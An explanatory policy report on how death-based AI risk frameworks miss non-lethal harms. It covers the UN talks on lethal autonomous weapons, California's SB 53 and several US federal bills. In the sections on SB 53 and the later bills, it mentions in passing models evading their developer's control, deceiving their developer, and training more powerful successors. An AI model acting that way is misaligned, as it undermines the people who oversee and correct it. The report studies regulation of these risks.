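# Non-lethal harms from autonomous systems that lethality-focused AI risk frameworks miss

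## What counts as a non-lethal harm, and what it means to key on deaths

In 2016 a Tesla crashed with its Autopilot driver-assistance software switched on, killing the driver. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists the crash among the failures of excessive automation. A program that advises officials whom to keep in custody can help to jail thousands of people in a year without killing anyone, so a measure based on deaths would count the crash but not this harm.

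Many laws, treaty talks and company policies on AI risk measure seriousness mainly by deaths. A framework is lethality-focused here if its scope or trigger depends mainly on deaths, even if it also counts serious injury or money. Deaths are a reasonable measure because people agree on what a death is and officials usually record it. Legislators who want to reserve heavy duties for the worst events also need a threshold that companies can apply in advance. But these frameworks miss some non-lethal harm, which means serious harm to a person other than death. A bad film recommendation or an hour's delay at an airport is not serious enough to count.

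### Four kinds of non-lethal harm

Bodily injury is the most familiar non-lethal harm. Police forces and armies use less-lethal weapons to incapacitate or disperse people at a low but nonzero risk of death. A person hit by one may survive but lose an eye. Most lethality-focused frameworks give serious injury some weight, so they neglect bodily injury less than other non-lethal harms. They tend to miss injuries that happen one at a time when their rules cover only events that injure many people at once.

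Loss of liberty covers arrest, jail and immigration detention, as well as milder restrictions such as a curfew or an ankle tag that reports the wearer's location. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide for businesses, notes that international law has no uniform definition of gross human rights abuses, but it lists arbitrary and prolonged detention, alongside torture and summary executions, among the practices that would generally qualify. Lawful detention takes away liberty too. A state may have good reason for it, but the detained person still loses something, and a casualty count leaves out that loss whether or not the detention is justified.

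Surveillance harms people by taking away their privacy, whether or not anything further happens to them. People who expect to be watched may also give up lawful speech, movement or association, which lawyers call a chilling effect. This effect is hard to document because it consists of things people did not do.

The remaining kind is lasting subjection to unchecked power, in which people live under an authority they cannot contest, remove or escape. It differs from detention because a detainee who can reach a judge still has a way out, while a whole population may have none even if most of its members are never detained. It is the hardest of the four to measure, and it does not happen at a single moment.

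One of these harms can lead to another. A camera network finds someone, the police jail that person, a guard injures them, and some detainees die. The death then enters the statistics, but the year of confinement before it does not. Automated systems can also harm people in ways that fall outside the four kinds. The United Nations working group on business and human rights has written that technological products can adversely affect virtually all internationally recognised human rights, and its list of AI's challenges includes discrimination and exclusion. A refused loan or a stopped benefit can ruin someone's life. The four kinds cover only cases in which a system hurts, watches or confines people, or helps someone to rule them.

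### From full automation to a recommendation followed by default

In this report, an autonomous system is one that selects people or acts on them without a human choosing each case. This includes a system whose recommendation takes effect unless someone overrides it, so the definition is broader than everyday usage. An engineering scale of ten levels of automation, published by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978 and reproduced by Shneiderman, helps show where the definition's boundary lies. Five of the levels appear below, each with an invented detention decision.

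| Level | Division of work | What it would look like in a detention case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The computer decides and acts, ignoring the human | A gate locks on a face match and no guard can open it |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the human | The program issues the order and notifies an officer |
| 6 | The computer acts unless a human vetoes in time | The order takes effect in an hour unless an officer cancels it |
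| 5 | The computer acts if the human approves | The order takes effect when an officer clicks "accept" |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option | The program recommends detention and an officer writes the order |

Every system at level 6 or above meets the definition. At level 6, an officer who does nothing has, in effect, detained someone. Levels 4 and 5 are harder to classify because a human formally makes every choice, so the answer depends on how officials respond to the system's recommendation.

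The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement action, including deportation. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, reports that officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. Officials also have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. In a statement quoted by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, the Home Office says that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that it sets no targets for acceptances. Both accounts may be accurate. Accepting a recommendation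 takes less work than rejecting one, but that alone does not establish that officials accept by default. Data on how often they reject recommendations and how long they spend on each would help settle the question.

In some settings, European law treats a decision as automated even when a person formally makes it. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that computes the probability that a person will meet future payments. SCHUFA's customers decide whether to lend, but the court, the European Union's highest, held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under the EU's data protection regulation where the lender "draws strongly" on it. British law now treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's summary of the regulator's updated guidance,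 the human needs real authority, an understanding of the output's basis and the ability to override it, so rubber-stamping does not suffice. In a draft impact assessment, however, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

So there is both legal precedent and practical reason to include the default end of the scale. Because an official normally signs a detention order, a definition restricted to full automation would leave out most detention. An agency could also avoid the definition by adding a clerk who approves everything, even though the harm to the detained person would be the same.

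The definition excludes recommendations that officials really do weigh and sometimes reject, because otherwise "autonomous" could cover any software that gives advice. Calling a system autonomous does not cancel the signing official's legal duty. It means that the official has stopped exercising judgement, which is, if anything, a reason to look harder at the official and at whoever set the caseload.

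Shneiderman objects to the ten levels for a different reason. A single scale from human control to automation implies that designers must give up one to get more of the other, but a well-designed system can have plenty of both. This is a sound point about design, and it means that a high level on the scale does not by itself show that nobody is in charge. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens later refined the scale by dividing automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These stages suit coercive systems fairly well. A detention tool may automate the analysis and, in practice, the choice of action, while officers carry it out. A remotely piloted drone may automate much of the flying but leave the choice of target to its operator.

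### Three ways of depending on deaths

A framework can depend on deaths through how it defines its subject. The United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, for example, have "lethal" in their title. If that word sets the boundary, a drone that picks out people in a crowd and fires rubber bullets at them may fall outside it, however many people it injures.

A framework can also depend on deaths through its threshold, the amount of harm or level of capability at which a duty begins to apply. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most capable general-purpose AI models, sets one at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Harm can fall short of such a threshold because it is a kind the threshold doesn't count or because it is spread across separate incidents. Ten thousand unlawful detentions with no injuries would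 add nothing to the casualty count. Sixty people each losing an eye would exceed the threshold only if the injuries came from a single incident.

A framework's dependence on deaths is hardest to notice when it comes from the records the framework uses. Shootings by American police give a sense of how large the resulting gap can be, although people rather than machines carry them out. *The Washington Post*'s "Fatal Force" database covers only people who die. Jacob Blake, whom an officer in Kenosha, Wisconsin, shot several times in August 2020, survived, so he is not in it. *National Burden of Injury and Deaths From Shootings by Police* (2024) reviewed public records of every shooting from 2015 to 2020 in which police injured someone. It found that 1,769 people were injured a year, 55% of them fatally. A register of deaths therefore misses the other 45%, or roughly 800 people a year. The review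 was done manually and took from July 2021 to April 2023, which partly explains why people settle for counting only deaths.

Gaps in the records also make the trigger harder to correct later. A regulator with data only on fatal events cannot tell whether an injury threshold is too high or what a detention threshold should be.

Most of these frameworks count serious injury or monetary loss as well as deaths, as California's does. They mainly leave out detention that causes no physical injury, surveillance, lasting subjection, and injuries scattered over many events. A harm that one framework leaves out may still be covered by another. The European rules on automated decisions, for example, apply whether or not anyone dies, so anyone who wants to show a real gap has to check them too.

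### Severity and probability

Conventional risk assessment considers both severity, or how bad a harm would be, and probability, or how likely it is to happen. Where human rights are at stake, the United Nations guide treats severity as the main factor and uses probability to help decide which potential harms to deal with first.

The guide breaks severity into three parts. Scale is the gravity of the harm, scope is the number of people it affects, and irremediability is the degree to which those people cannot be restored to their earlier situation or an equivalent one. "Large-scale" usually refers to numbers, but here numbers belong to scope. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a non-binding method for assessing AI systems, keeps the same three parts but calls the last one "reversibility" and includes the duration of the harm in scope. Its assessments are also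 meant to cover cumulative effects, which a single-incident rule excludes by definition.

Death is as grave and as irremediable as harm gets, so a death count does capture severe harm, but it leaves out harms just short of death. Nobody can give back four years in prison, and under the United Nations guide, financial compensation matters only so far as it can restore the person's earlier situation. According to the UNGP Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact*, which explains the terms for companies, a harm can count as severe even if it is extreme on only one of the three measures.

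Shneiderman's ranking of applications shows how easily the risk of death becomes the dividing line. He puts "life-critical" systems such as cars and pacemakers at the top, partly because their consequences may be irreversible. He puts legal systems in a middle band with medicine and finance, where there may be time to think over a recommendation. That is reasonable for an investment portfolio, but in a detention case the person may be in a cell while the official thinks it over, and that lost time is also irreversible.

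Giving priority to severe harms also supports legislators who concentrate on rare disasters, because a low probability does not justify ignoring a harm that would kill thousands. To use invented figures, suppose that one system has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 60 people in a single accident, and that another will almost certainly lead to the wrongful detention of 2,000 people for 30 days each. The first has an expected toll of 0.06 deaths a year, while the second takes 60,000 days of liberty, or about 164 years. Only the first could cross a threshold of 50 casualties from one event, because a casualty threshold gives no weight to days in detention. Whether the second system is worse depends on how many of those days one would weigh against a life, and on how much extra weight a sudden mass death deserves.

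## The United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons in armed conflict. The treaty has always dealt with injury as well as death. Its full title refers to weapons that may be "excessively injurious" or have indiscriminate effects, and one of its protocols bans lasers designed to blind.

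The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out. The convention applies only in armed conflict. Delegates argue mostly about international humanitarian law, which limits whom soldiers may attack and by what means. Police officers outside a war answer to human rights law, which is stricter about the use of force.

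In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, warned the Human Rights Council about these weapons. The CCW's Fifth Review Conference later set up a Group of Governmental Experts on new technologies for "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (UN, 2025). The emphasis on lethality may have come from Heyns's office, which deals with unlawful killing. Campaigners reinforced this emphasis by talking about "killer robots". Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, argues that this language distracts from the rapid progress states are making on systems not designed mainly to kill.

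The group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 dates from 2023. According to the UN document, states asked the group to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

### What the draft covers

The group worked from a running draft. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under clause B, such a system still falls within the characterisation even if soldiers can use it without killing anyone, for instance to wound people or wreck equipment. Clause C allows states to change the characterisation later or to exclude certain types of system.

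An earlier version defined "lethal". Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair's team removed the definition in December and replaced "death" with "loss of life".

Delegations can read the resulting compromise in two ways. Suppose an army sends a self-targeting rubber-bullet drone over a crowd in an occupied town. The main sentence seems to cover the drone, because a rubber-bullet gun is a weapon and the people are targets. But clause B is about what "a LAWS" can be used for, and a LAWS is a system that already counts as lethal. The clause clearly keeps a missile-carrying drone within the draft even when it only wounds people, but it less clearly brings in a drone that nobody designed to kill.

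Delegates' statements on 31 August 2026 differed on whether the draft covers weapons designed to injure but not kill, according to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine-made transcript. France understood the text to cover weapons designed to injure or kill people as well as to damage or destroy objects. Italy said clause B was about a system that is "lethal by nature", even when soldiers use it only to injure. On Italy's reading, the rubber-bullet drone might not be covered, although less-lethal weapons do sometimes kill, and the draft does not indicate how deadly a weapon must be to be covered.

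A weapon outside the draft would still be subject to humanitarian law, which applies to every weapon in armed conflict. For example, an army may not fire rubber bullets at civilians, even though the bullets rarely kill. The draft adds more specific measures, such as human judgement and control over the system's effects, limits on how long and over what area it operates, a way to switch it off in time, and realistic testing. The dispute over the adjective matters because an army whose weapon fell outside the draft would not have to take these measures.

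### Who wants the word, and why

On 31 August the United States proposed that the definition require a system to be able to identify, select and engage a target "with lethal force". South Korea made a similar proposal that afternoon. According to the UN transcript, its delegate argued that "lethal" is an important part of the group's mandate and that the compromise was meant to keep the word's plain meaning. The delegate also said that adding the phrase would reassure the states worried about losing "lethal", and that clause B could stay as it was.

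China set out a narrower view in 2018, when it endorsed a ban on using such weapons. Wyatt lists five characteristics in China's definition, the first being a sufficient payload and an intention to use lethal force. This would exclude drones carrying less-than-lethal munitions, such as an automated version of the remotely operated Skunkcopter. Another characteristic was that the weapon could not be stopped once it was active. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support the ban with little effect on its own programmes.

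According to another UN transcript, Sierra Leone has asked the group to delete "lethal" throughout, arguing that the word has no basis in humanitarian law. Panama makes the same legal point but would keep clause B as a compromise. Its delegate added that humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their property, so restricting the text to killing would reinterpret existing law. France also opposes a definition of lethality. Ireland and New Zealand defended the compromise, and New Zealand warned that adding lethality to the main sentence could make the characterisation too narrow or contradict clause B.

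Panama is right that the law protects people from injury, but this does not settle how broad a new instrument should be. States can write special rules for one kind of weapon without changing the law on the rest, as they have done for landmines. A stronger reason to drop the word "lethal" is that lethality often depends on how soldiers use a system. The same launcher, for example, might fire rubber or live rounds. Wyatt cites the defence scholar Ajey Lele, who argues that for this reason no definition based on lethality can be foolproof.

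Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, warn that a focus on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" may let other risky systems escape legal and regulatory attention. These include military systems that carry no weapon and software that helps commanders decide whom to attack.

The case for keeping the word "lethal" is mostly diplomatic. The word is in the mandate, so states can object that they agreed to discuss only lethal weapons. Under a consensus rule, that objection can block a text, however strong the legal arguments against it. Ukraine's delegate made the point more generally, saying that an instrument's effectiveness will depend on states' readiness to accept it.

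The compromise remained unsettled until the end of the session. According to the UN transcript for 3 September, the chair asked delegates to leave the paragraph alone because it might still change. The group adopted its final report by consensus at the close of the session. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts the inclusion of a characterisation among the report's positive elements.

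### Definitions without "lethal"

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, uses the term "autonomous weapon systems", without "lethal". Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines these as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors detect heat, movement, shape or other signals. It applies force when a signal matches a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The definition includes weapons that don't need artificial intelligence, such as landmines, some loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, and the guns that ships use to shoot down incoming missiles.

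The definition is broad about harm but fairly narrow about autonomy. It leaves out weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen. It also leaves out programs that advise commanders, even where an officer accepts nearly every recommendation. Dropping the word "lethal" therefore does not solve the problem of a targeting list that soldiers approve by default.

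In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states not to narrow the draft's characterisation. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on systems triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The ban would apply regardless of how badly the person was hurt, which makes it more useful for addressing non-lethal harm than any general statement about injury. But the proposed wording still refers to "LAWS", so the uncertainty over weapons not designed to kill would carry over into the ban.

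The US Defense Department has had its own rule, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. Under its definition, which Wyatt calls the most common one, a weapon is fully autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". This definition does not include the word "lethal" either. The directive, as revised in January 2023, applies to both lethal and non-lethal force, whether kinetic, such as a bullet, or non-kinetic, such as a jamming signal.

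Under the 2023 text, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt. Exemptions cover systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and human-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people. The rubber-bullet drone would qualify for none of these because it strikes people with a physical projectile, so its developers would need senior approval even if it had never killed anyone.

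So the United States has asked in Geneva for a restriction to lethal force that its own directive does not contain. These positions are compatible, because a government may accept more review from its own officials than from an international instrument, particularly when it can rewrite the policy or, as Wyatt notes of the 2012 version, grant waivers from it. But the directive shows that a large military can work with a definition that includes non-lethal weapons.

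### Jammers and other harmless systems

The argument for keeping "lethal" is that, without it, the definition would cover radio jammers, decoys and much other equipment that hurts nobody. Conn and colleagues give this worry some support on different grounds. They point out that autonomous functions are found throughout modern weapons and that most definitions of autonomous weapons already fit some systems that states have deemed legal. They conclude that nobody can meaningfully regulate these weapons as a single class, and recommend assessing particular functions instead, such as the use of face recognition to pick human targets.

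The Red Cross definition covers only weapons that apply force, which excludes some harmless systems, such as a self-steering supply truck. It is less clear whether a jammer qualifies, because people can disagree about whether a radio signal is force, and the Pentagon's directive treats some non-kinetic effects as force. The directive handles jammers through its exemption, which depends on the type of force and whether the target is a person or equipment. The exemption distinguishes a jammer from a drone that fires rubber bullets, whereas a lethality requirement would exclude both.

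Including a system in the characterisation does not ban it. France's delegate argued that the characterisation should be broad because it only marks out the subject, and later paragraphs set out which systems to prohibit or restrict. Clause C would also let states exclude jammers by name.

These answers have drawbacks, since every system inside the definition may need testing and legal review, and exemptions take time to negotiate among 128 states that must all agree. A government with a large electronic-warfare programme also has a reason to prefer the simple exclusion. A jammer exemption would address that government's concern without leaving out weapons that injure people.

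The table applies the competing texts to some invented examples. In each, the system chooses its own targets after someone switches it on.

| Example | Draft of December 2025 | Draft with "lethal force" added | Red Cross definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that shoots enemy soldiers | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Army drone that fires rubber bullets at people in a war | Disputed | Probably outside | Inside |
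| Ship's gun that destroys incoming missiles | Inside | Probably inside if clause B stays | Inside |
| Jammer aimed at enemy radios | Depends on whether it is a weapon | Outside | Depends on whether jamming is force |
| Police drone that fires rubber bullets at a protest, with no war | Outside | Outside | Inside, though the Red Cross paper leaves policing aside |
| Police drone that kills a suspect, with no war | Outside | Outside | Inside, with the same proviso |

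### Force used by police

The last two rows concern a separate gap. Deleting "lethal" might extend the draft to the army's rubber-bullet drone, but not to the police drone, because the CCW applies only in armed conflict. A police drone that shot and killed someone would be excluded for the same reason. Closing this gap would require a different body of law or a different forum.

By contrast, the 2026 negotiations narrowed the text's legal scope. Human Rights Watch reports that certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on weakening the text, and that the final report refers only to international humanitarian law, where an earlier version referred to international law as a whole. Turkey had objected to the broader wording in one paragraph on 31 August, arguing that humanitarian law governs the conduct of hostilities. The conduct of hostilities is a reasonable description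 of the CCW's subject, but this focus means that an instrument written there will do little to protect protesters.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues for a treaty that covers peacetime policing as well as war, based on human rights law, which applies in both. Under that law, an officer may use force only if it is necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to it, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could meet these conditions. A machine might miss a tone of voice or a facial expression, and it could not calm a frightened person by talking to them. People may also behave differently when they face a machine, and the machine could mistake their fear for a threat.

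Much of this part of Human Rights Watch's argument is about killing, but its points about peaceful assembly bear more directly on non-lethal harm. Police may use force to disperse a crowd only in exceptional circumstances, and someone has to judge whether the crowd is violent, who in it is violent and how much force is enough. A machine that gasses a peaceful march violates the marchers' rights even if no one dies. Human Rights Watch adds that the threat of such weapons, especially in the hands of abusive governments, could frighten people out of protesting. It also says that developing and using AI-based weapons would probably require mass surveillance, which would harm people's privacy before any weapon was fired.

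The weakest part of Human Rights Watch's case is its prediction that machines are unlikely ever to interpret people as well as a person does. A legal instrument that rested on this prediction would lose its justification if the machines improved. The group's argument about accountability is less vulnerable to such improvements, because a court can punish an officer, but it is unclear whom it could punish for an attack that no operator could have foreseen. Human Rights Watch also acknowledges that human police violate rights, sometimes egregiously, so a fair comparison would compare machines with real officers, not ideal ones.

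Heyns took a less absolute view of policing. According to Wyatt, he wrote that a police weapon would remain under meaningful human control if a person had authorised the specific target and the specific use of force, even if the weapon acted some time later. This standard would allow some automation, but not a drone that selects its own targets in a crowd.

The human rights rules that Human Rights Watch relies on already bind states, and national laws on police force apply whatever device police use. But no international rule has been written specifically for police use of weapons that choose their own targets. The Red Cross warns in its August paper that anti-personnel systems developed for armies risk ending up in law enforcement, where their use would probably breach human rights law. If so, a ban on developing them for war would also protect some civilians in peacetime, even though the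 CCW does not cover the police.

### The November 2026 review conference

The member states took up the group's report at their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding protocol. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 70 of the 128 CCW members supported moving to negotiations, which is a majority but not enough under a consensus rule.

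Drawing on press reports, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

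Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference settled on a weaker decision. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. By then, Stop Killer Robots, the campaign coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded, had counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, while the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate.

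The new mandate still concerns lethal autonomous weapons systems, and Stanciuc reports that the instrument will come under international humanitarian law. The experts can return to rubber bullets and jammers when they write the definition, because a compromise like clause B fits within a mandate that has "lethal" in its title, but they have no similar opening to address policing. Human Rights Watch wants states to negotiate in a forum that decides by vote, where Russia or the United States could refuse to join a treaty but could not stop other states from writing one.

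## California's frontier AI law and the developers' thresholds for severe harm

Any instrument the Geneva talks produce will bind states that use weapons, whereas the American laws on catastrophic AI risk bind companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. California enacted one of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

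A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". It must also summarise its risk assessments when it deploys a new frontier model, and regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. The law does not let the state block a model. If the law's definitions leave out a harm, the main consequence is that developers need not assess it or publish anything about it.

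### The definition of catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above the law's threshold: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property loss, from a single incident. In that incident the model must also do something on a short list:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
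- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

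The casualty number changed while the bill was before the legislature. An early California State Assembly analysis gave the threshold as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Legislators narrowed the bill in other respects to meet opponents' concerns. According to a later Assembly analysis, they dropped independent audits planned for 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk.

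### Ten thousand wrongful detentions

Suppose an agency uses a frontier model to screen people for detention, and the model's orders take effect unless an official cancels them. The model makes systematic errors, and officers wrongly hold 10,000 people for 30 days each. Nobody dies or suffers a physical injury.

The casualty clause is the most obvious obstacle, since a month's detention is neither death nor, in ordinary language, an injury. But the law does not define "serious injury", and elsewhere it uses the narrower phrases "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury". A lawyer could argue that legislators wrote "physical" where they meant it, so "serious injury" also covers severe psychiatric harm. Only 51 of the 10,000 detainees, or about one in 200, would have to suffer such harm to meet the threshold. Even if a court accepted this argument, it would count only the psychiatric harm,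 not the detention itself.

The property clause would not cover these detentions, because losses would have to exceed $100,000 per person, or about $3,300 for each day in custody. If each detainee lost $200 a day in wages, and a court treated wages as property, the total would be $60 million, or 6% of the threshold.

The law does not define "incident", so whether the errors count as a single incident depends on how they happened. If one faulty update flagged all 10,000 people overnight, a court might well see one incident with many victims. But most detention programmes work through cases one at a time, and if the errors built up over a year in dozens of offices, the developer could describe them as 10,000 separate incidents.

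The list of conduct is a second firm obstacle. The model has not helped anyone build a weapon. Nor has it evaded anyone's control, because it did the job the agency gave it, though badly. That leaves the list of crimes, which includes neither false imprisonment nor kidnapping. Assault is the nearest fit, because officers may use force in an arrest. But the test is whether the model's own conduct would be a listed crime if a human committed it, and someone who mistakenly tells the police to arrest a stranger has probably not assaulted that stranger. The clause also applies only if there was no meaningful human oversight, so the developer would point to the officials who could have cancelled each order.

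The exclusion for lawful activity is also relevant if the agency is federal, but it would not apply to a county jail. An officer can detain the wrong person through a reasonable mistake and still be acting within the law. The exclusion would probably remove those cases but not the ones in which officers broke the law.

| Clause of SB 53 | Do the 10,000 detentions satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Frontier model | Yes, by assumption |
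| Foreseeable risk and material contribution | Probably, since the model selects the people |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | No, unless psychiatric harm counts |
| More than $1 billion in property loss | No |
| Single incident | Arguable, depending on how the errors arose |
| No meaningful human oversight | Arguable, depending on what officials did |
| Listed conduct | Almost certainly not |
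| Outside the exclusion for lawful federal activity | Yes for a state or local agency, arguable for a federal one |

To cover this case, legislators would have to change at least two clauses. They would have to add false imprisonment to the list of crimes and also add a threshold that counts detention, for example in days, because the 10,000 detentions add nothing to the casualty count.

Incident reporting has a lower threshold, but it still depends mainly on physical harm. A loss of control or a theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) is a critical safety incident if it causes even one bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can count before anyone is hurt, but only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, so the definition of catastrophic risk still applies.

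California has also scheduled no review of its definition of "catastrophic risk", which determines the harms its law covers. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which companies are covered, namely "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

An agency can run a detention programme on software far simpler than the frontier model assumed in the example. SB 53 would not apply to such a programme, even if it killed people.

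### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that every American bill it compared set a high threshold for casualties or financial harm, between 50 and 100 deaths or above $1 billion. On that basis, the 10,000 detentions would not meet the thresholds in New York and Illinois, for the same reason as in California.

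In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte circulated a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which borrowed the state laws' casualty threshold of more than 50 people. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out that the draft left out the states' requirement that the casualties come from a single incident. Injuries from many separate events might therefore have counted together toward the threshold, which would have improved coverage of harm from less-lethal weapons but not of detention.

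Within weeks, the rule reappeared in Obernolte's July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which copies SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the single incident, the four crimes and the exclusion of lawful federal activity. But the bill drops the condition that a loss of control or a theft of weights must injure someone before the developer has to report it. A commentary on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, observes that the provisions with "actual teeth", such as the emergency authority, still apply only where there is catastrophic risk.

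Unlike SB 53, the July bill also uses the definition in a test of whether the largest developers have reduced their risks enough. Licensed outside organisations would apply the test, which requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The test places no limit on which benefits count, but it includes only catastrophic harms. If a model helped police catch burglars but also led them to jail innocent people, the assessor would count the arrests as a benefit but ignore the wrongful jailings. The narrow definition could therefore lead an assessor to approve a model whose ordinary harms exceeded its benefits.

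*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that Congress had before it by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards.

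The SAFE AI Act could also cover non-lethal harm through liability. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Someone wrongly jailed by a screening model is a third party in the ordinary sense, and liability doesn't require a minimum number of victims. The developer would probably reply that the model recommended detentions, as the agency intended, and that only the results were wrong.

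The sponsors focus on other harms. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs named threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised FRONTIER Act widens the idea of catastrophic risk to include AI systems that train their own more powerful successors. The article also describes a report commissioned by California's governor that calls for state powers to cap such self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Senator Maria Cantwell's outline had the most open-ended wording from Congress that autumn. It was meant to address catastrophic risks "and other AI harms" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier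 AI*, 2026).

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been showing to members of Congress. According to Politico's account, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damages. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

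This is narrower than SB 53 in a way the numbers don't show, because it omits SB 53's list of crimes, as well as chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model under its developer's control committed a series of assaults, the government could not use this power however many people were hurt, so it would not matter whether false imprisonment resembles assault.

The procedure for suspending a model would also be demanding. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

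TechSpot joked that killing 49 people and causing $999 million of damage "isn't really a problem". Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) summarises harsher critics, who called the proposal autocratic and argued that it lets technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. In a November statement quoted by Hashim and colleagues, a group of researchers and writers accused Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

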